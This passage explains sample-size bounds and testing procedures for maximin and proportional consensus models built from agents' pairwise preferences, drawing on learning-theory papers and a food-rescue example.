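The bound is also pessimistic. Five yes-or-no attributes can describe only 32 options, which form 496 pairs. If an agent's answers depended only on those attributes and never changed, answering each pair once would reveal all of its preferences. The formula also allows for agents whose answers change or depend on things the attributes leave out. It adds up the risks for all 3,840 models as if they were unrelated, although many of them give the same answer to most comparisons.

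### Model classes with infinitely many members

There are infinitely many linear scoring rules, so the formula for finite classes does not apply to them directly. But on any finite sample, these rules can give only finitely many different combinations of answers. On 45 comparisons, rules with seven weights can produce at most about 16.6 million of the 35 trillion possible combinations. The Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures how flexible a class of models is by the size of the largest set of comparisons that its models can decide in every possible way. For linear rules with seven weights, it is 7.

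Qiu (2024), in *Representative Social Choice*, applies the VC dimension to collective decisions, from jury trials to the training of language models. A mechanism sees a random sample of answers, each from some individual on some issue, and picks a set of decisions from a limited class. For yes-or-no issues and a class of VC dimension V, the sample is large enough if it contains at least

(c/ε²) × V × (ln V + ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ))

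answers, where c is an unspecified constant. The decisions that match the most sampled answers then come within 2ε of the best achievable average. Qiu explains why a bound for a single fixed model would not do: once someone picks the decisions to maximise agreement with the sample, that agreement is no longer an unbiased estimate of agreement in the population.

Qiu's guarantee is about the average. If 3,000 people give one answer each, the sample can show that a model matches 80% of answers, but not whether the other 20% come from the same few people every time. For maximin, the bound has to hold for each agent's own comparisons, with δ/n in place of δ.

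A class that treats every pair separately, like the 1,024 models for the ten pairs, gives maximin the most room for compromise on recorded comparisons, but it cannot generalise to other pairs. Its VC dimension grows with the number of pairs, and a model's choice on pair 3 does not constrain its choice on an eleventh pair.

Blair, Armstrong and colleagues (2026), in *Probably Approximately Consensus*, derive a bound with explicit constants for online deliberation, where participants approve or disapprove of statements. The paper places the statements on a line, for example from unregulated AI development to a permanent ban on advanced systems, and assumes that each of n participants approves everything within one interval. A statement's score is its approvals minus its disapprovals. The goal is to find the interval with the highest expected score, counting statements outside it as zero.

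Intervals are a simple class because an interval that contains two points also contains every point between them. Even so, the bound on the number of sampled statements grows with n²/ε². With 100 participants and ε = δ = 0.01, it is about 113 billion. In simulations, Blair and colleagues usually reached the guaranteed accuracy with at most about 138,000 statements.

Part of the excess comes from the units of ε. Scores run from −n to n, where n is the number of participants, so an ε of 0.01 is a hundredth of one vote. If ε is instead 5% of n and δ is 0.05, n cancels out and about 274,000 statements suffice for a group of any size.

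Participants don't have to judge every statement. With 100,000 statements in order, a search that halves the remaining range with each question finds either end of the interval a person approves of in about 17 questions, and the simulated participants each needed slightly more than 30 questions in total. Asking only some of the participants about each statement worked much worse. The search relies on each person approving of a single interval of statements and answering consistently. The method also maximises net approval, so like Qiu's, it protects the average rather than the worst-off participant.

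### Asking more of the worst-served agent

Collecting the same number of comparisons from everyone can waste effort on agents who are easy to satisfy. In multi-distribution learning, a learner can request examples from any of k sources and tries to minimize the worst error across them. With one source per agent, this is the maximin problem.

*Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning* (Zhang, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) gives a method that needs about (V + k)/ε² examples in total, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. No method can use substantially fewer. The method resembles the reweighting procedure for lotteries, but the learner also collects more examples from a source as its weight rises. Because the sources share one model, the learner needs about V/ε² examples to handle the complexity of the class, however many sources there are, plus about 1/ε² to check each source.

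The method returns a lottery over models. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, any method that returns a single model from the class needs at least on the order of V × k/ε² examples in the hardest cases. For seven weights and 19 agents, V + k is 26 and V × k is 133. A group that insists on one readable rule therefore cannot rely on the smaller sample size that the lottery allows.

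Going back to the agents after every answer would also be impractical. Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao (2025), in *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling*, show that about √k rounds are enough to keep the total number of questions nearly optimal, again ignoring logarithmic factors. For 100 agents, this suggests roughly ten rounds. They also prove that far fewer rounds can be enough when one model fits every agent perfectly, but then the agents have no conflict to resolve.

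The group must still draw the extra comparisons at random from the decisions the agent will face. If it instead picks cases the agent has complained about, the model will look worse for that agent than it is.

### A margin for the proportional share

A model that only just gives an agent its proportional share on the sample may well give it less in use. The remedy is a margin. An agent's share is never more than 1/n. If the sample satisfaction ŝ_i is within ε of the truth, then

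ŝ_i ≥ 1/n + ε

guarantees that agent i gets its share. For three agents and an ε of 5 points, each needs at least 38.3% on the sample.

For an agent whose best attainable satisfaction b_i is below 100%, the share is b_i/n, but the group must estimate b_i from the same sample. An error of ε in b_i changes the share by ε/n, so the margin becomes ε + ε/n, or 6.7 points in the example. If an agent falls short of its estimated share by more than this margin, the model fails the test. If every model in the class leaves some agent that far short, no model in the class is proportional. When an agent's satisfaction is within the margin of its estimated share, above or below, the group needs more data to tell whether the agent gets its share.

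A separate test makes the margin much smaller, because the group has fixed the model beforehand and the number of models no longer matters. Suppose the 19 food-rescue stakeholders each use 30 of their 45 comparisons to choose a model and 15 to test it. If a stakeholder's true satisfaction is below 1/19, the probability that they match the model on five or more of the 15 is less than 0.08%. If all 19 stakeholders reach at least five matches, the group can conclude that the model is proportional with a risk of error below 1.5%. Small samples can confirm little more than the proportional share, because for the stricter benchmark of one half, every stakeholder would need at least 14 matches out of 15 to keep the risk below 5%.

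Agents who have answered fewer comparisons need wider margins. One can subtract each agent's margin before applying maximin, as with the errors of learned stand-ins. Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024) do this in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* for policies learned from several parties' comparisons. They work out which reward functions are still plausible for each party, judge every policy by the least favourable of these, and choose the policy that does best. Their guarantees cover the average, the Nash criterion and maximin.

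*Fair Division Under Inaccurate Preferences* (Dang, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) studies how an algorithm can divide goods without causing envy between agents when it sees only inaccurate values for each good. If the true values can be anything, some envy may be unavoidable, and the amount depends on the size of the errors. If the true values are random, an envy-free allocation exists with high probability despite the errors. Dang and colleagues prove this for errors of limited size by showing that there are usually allocations in which every agent prefers its own goods by a wide margin, so small errors cannot reverse the preference.

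### Two opposite biases in a measured minimum

Choosing a model for its minimum score across agents inflates that minimum on the data used for the choice, because the search favours models that scored well on that sample by chance. Taking the lowest of several noisy scores has the opposite effect, because noise has often pushed the lowest score down.

Suppose ten agents all have a true satisfaction of 70% and each takes a test of 50 comparisons. Each agent's score has a standard deviation of 6.5 points. The lowest of ten such scores is on average about 1.54 standard deviations below the mean, so the measured minimum is about 60%. With 100 agents it would be about 54%, although every agent's true satisfaction is still 70%. Longer tests reduce this error, and with 200 comparisons each, the measured minimum for ten agents would be about 65%.

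Both biases appear if ten agents each answer 50 comparisons by tossing a coin. Every model then has a true satisfaction of 50% for every agent. For a model chosen in advance, the measured minimum across agents averages about 39%. If the group instead tries 100 unrelated models and keeps the one with the highest minimum, that minimum averages about 48%. The biases nearly cancel here, but either one can dominate. The measured minimum is too high when the model class is large and there are few agents, and too low in the opposite case.

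New test data remove the inflation from choosing the model, but taking the lowest score still introduces a bias. To address this, the group can test the lowest-scoring agent again on new comparisons. The second score is an unbiased estimate of that agent's satisfaction. On average, the lowest first score is no higher than the true minimum, and the second score is no lower, because the retested agent may not be the one who is truly worst off. In the example with ten agents at 70%, the lowest first score is about 60% and the second score is about 70%.

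### Comparisons of a different kind

None of these bounds covers future comparisons of a different kind from those in the sample. A sample without frozen donations, however large, gives no direct evidence about how the model handles them. If frozen donations make up 30% of future decisions and the model satisfies an agent on 90% of the rest, it could satisfy that agent on as few as 63% of all decisions.

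A change in the mix can also change which agent is worst off, even if the model and the preferences stay the same:

| | Ordinary donations | Frozen donations | 10% frozen | 50% frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 90% | 40% | 85% | 65% |
| Agent 2 | 80% | 70% | 79% | 75% |

Agent 2 is the less satisfied agent when a tenth of the donations are frozen, but agent 1 is when half are. A maximin model chosen for the first mix may therefore protect the wrong agent under the second.

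If the group can list the kinds of comparison in advance, it can measure satisfaction separately for each kind and calculate the result for any mix. It can also apply maximin to every combination of agent and kind, as if each were a separate agent. A minimum of 60% across all the combinations guarantees every agent at least 60% under any mix. This needs more data. With ten agents and four kinds of comparison, the formula for 3,840 models requires 3,127 comparisons of each kind from each agent. Protecting rare cases may also lower satisfaction on common ones.

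Even comparisons of a familiar kind can leave some of a model's weights uncertain. If the pantries in nearly every pair are equally far away, a model can fit the answers well with almost any weight for distance. The error shows up only when the group has to choose between a near pantry and a distant one. The guarantee that Zhong and colleagues prove accounts for this problem with a factor that is large when the best policy depends on combinations of features that hardly differ between the options in the recorded comparisons. Their method also penalizes policies whose value depends on such combinations, because the plausible reward functions differ most there.

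### New agents

A maximin search adjusts the model to the agents it includes, so their lowest satisfaction is a poor guide to how a newcomer will fare. The group can get a better one by testing the model on agents whose answers played no part in the choice. Suppose that n such held-out agents and one newcomer are random draws from the same population, and that each takes a test of the same length. Every order of the n + 1 scores is equally likely, so

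P(the newcomer scores below all n held-out agents) ≤ 1/(n + 1).

That is 5% for 19 held-out agents and 1% for 99. The argument makes no assumption about how satisfaction varies in the population.

The sample size is the number of agents, not the number of answers, so 19 agents with 100 answers each count as 19 cases. *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (2018) describes each subject (here, an agent) as a draw from a population and each observation as a draw from that subject's own distribution. An observation from a new subject is not interchangeable with pooled observations in which some subjects appear many times. Lee, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, adapt standard methods for prediction ranges to such grouped data, and *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (2026) covers new subjects who have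 already supplied some observations.

The 5% is an average over all possible groups of 19 held-out agents. By chance, a group could contain only agents who are easy to satisfy. The probability that more than 10% of the population would score below the worst of the 19 is 0.9^19, or about 14%. Being 95% sure that no more than 5% of the population would score below the worst held-out agent requires 59 held-out agents.

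Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, find a similar limit for average performance. They treat generalising to new users separately from generalising to new examples from the same users. With a fixed number of users, their bound on the generalisation gap for new users never reaches zero, however many examples each user supplies. Suppose satisfaction has a mean of 70% in the population and a standard deviation of 20 points. With 50 comparisons from each of 20 people, the estimate of the mean has a standard error of 4.7 points. Unlimited comparisons from the same 20 people would lower it only to 4.5, but one comparison from each of 1,000 people would lower it to 1.4.

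For a fixed total number of examples, the bound is therefore tightest with one example per person. That works for maximising the average but not for maximin, because we can learn almost nothing from a single answer about how well the model serves the person who gave it. Maximin requires many people to cover the population, and many answers from each to find out who is worst off.

Some fairness guarantees for new people allow a few exceptions. In *Envy-Free Classification*, Balcan, Noothigattu and colleagues (2018) study whether a rule that is envy-free for a sample of people is also envy-free for everyone else. A rule assigns each person an outcome, such as an advertisement, possibly at random. It is envy-free if nobody would prefer another person's chances to their own.

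If a rule can take any form, having no envy in the sample does not guarantee low envy in the population unless the sample is enormous. In one constructed case with q features, even a sample of 4^q/2 people (more than 500,000 for ten features) is too small. Any way of extending the rule beyond that sample very probably leaves substantial envy in at least one in 25 random pairs of people. A much smaller sample is enough if the rule mixes a few simple rules from a limited class. If such a rule produces no envy in the sample, one person envies the other by more than 4γ in at most a fraction 7γ of pairs in the population, where utilities run from 0 to 1. The sample size needed grows roughly with 1/γ². With γ = 0.01, at most 7% of pairs show envy above 0.04.

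Like the proof of the maximin bound, the proof for a finite class uses Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound. But this guarantee can allow a few pairs in a hundred to be envious. That may be acceptable in advertising, whereas maximin is meant to protect the people such an allowance leaves out.

### Predicting what a newcomer wants

A few answers from a new user can make up for the lack of earlier data. In *PAL*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) represent each user's preferences as a weighted mixture of a few typical ones. The method learns the typical preferences from all users' comparisons, so a new user's answers only have to determine the weights. The researchers tested it on summaries of Reddit posts, where most users preferred longer summaries and a minority preferred shorter ones. The table shows how often each method correctly predicted a user's choice.

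| Method | Users in the training data | New users |
|---|---|---|
| One model for all users | 58.9% | 55.4% |
| Earlier personalised method with five clusters | 91.1% | 54.6% |
| PAL, with ten comparisons per new user | 92.8% | 91.6% |

The earlier method was almost as accurate as PAL for known users but hardly better than chance for new ones. A test on known users alone would not have shown this difference. PAL predicted new users' choices about as well as known users' choices when it had 20 comparisons from each new user.

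The task was easy, however, because summary length determined every answer and there were only two tastes. Barreto and colleagues used a harder test with 500 simulated newcomers, each of whom liked or disliked 13 features of a text. Their method, which also learns common features first and then a newcomer's weights, was right about 70% of the time after ten examples from each newcomer. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, two general-purpose language models of the time, did no better than chance with the same number of examples.

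These methods predict what a newcomer wants, but they do not make the consensus model serve that person any better. The predicted answers can stand in for the newcomer's own when checking whether the newcomer would be badly off, though the check is only as accurate as the predictions. Chen and colleagues warn that PAL will not generalise to users whose preferences lie outside the mixtures it has learned. Those are often the newcomers whom a consensus model serves worst. A prediction that a newcomer would be badly off is therefore a good reason to ask for more answers, but a favourable prediction is weak reassurance for someone unlike the earlier agents.

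### A test procedure

A group that wants to check a consensus model can proceed in this order:

1. Fix the measure of satisfaction, the model class, the benchmark, and the tolerated error and risk before looking at any results.
2. Set aside some agents at random, at least 19 if possible. From each remaining agent, set aside a random part of the comparisons for a first test and another part for a second.
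3. Choose the maximin model using only the comparisons that are left. Do not report its minimum on these as the final result.
4. Calculate each remaining agent's satisfaction in the first test, subtract the margin and compare the result with the benchmark. Record a pass, a clear failure or an undecided case for each agent.
5. Give the agent with the lowest score the second test, and report both scores.
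6. Break the results down by kind of comparison, and recalculate the minimum for every mix that the group considers realistic. List the kinds that the data do not cover.
7. Test the model on the agents set aside in step 2. Report their lowest score together with their number, since 1/(n + 1) limits the risk that a newcomer from the same population would score lower.
8. If any result leads the group to change the model, collect new test data before repeating the procedure, because the old test has now influenced the choice.
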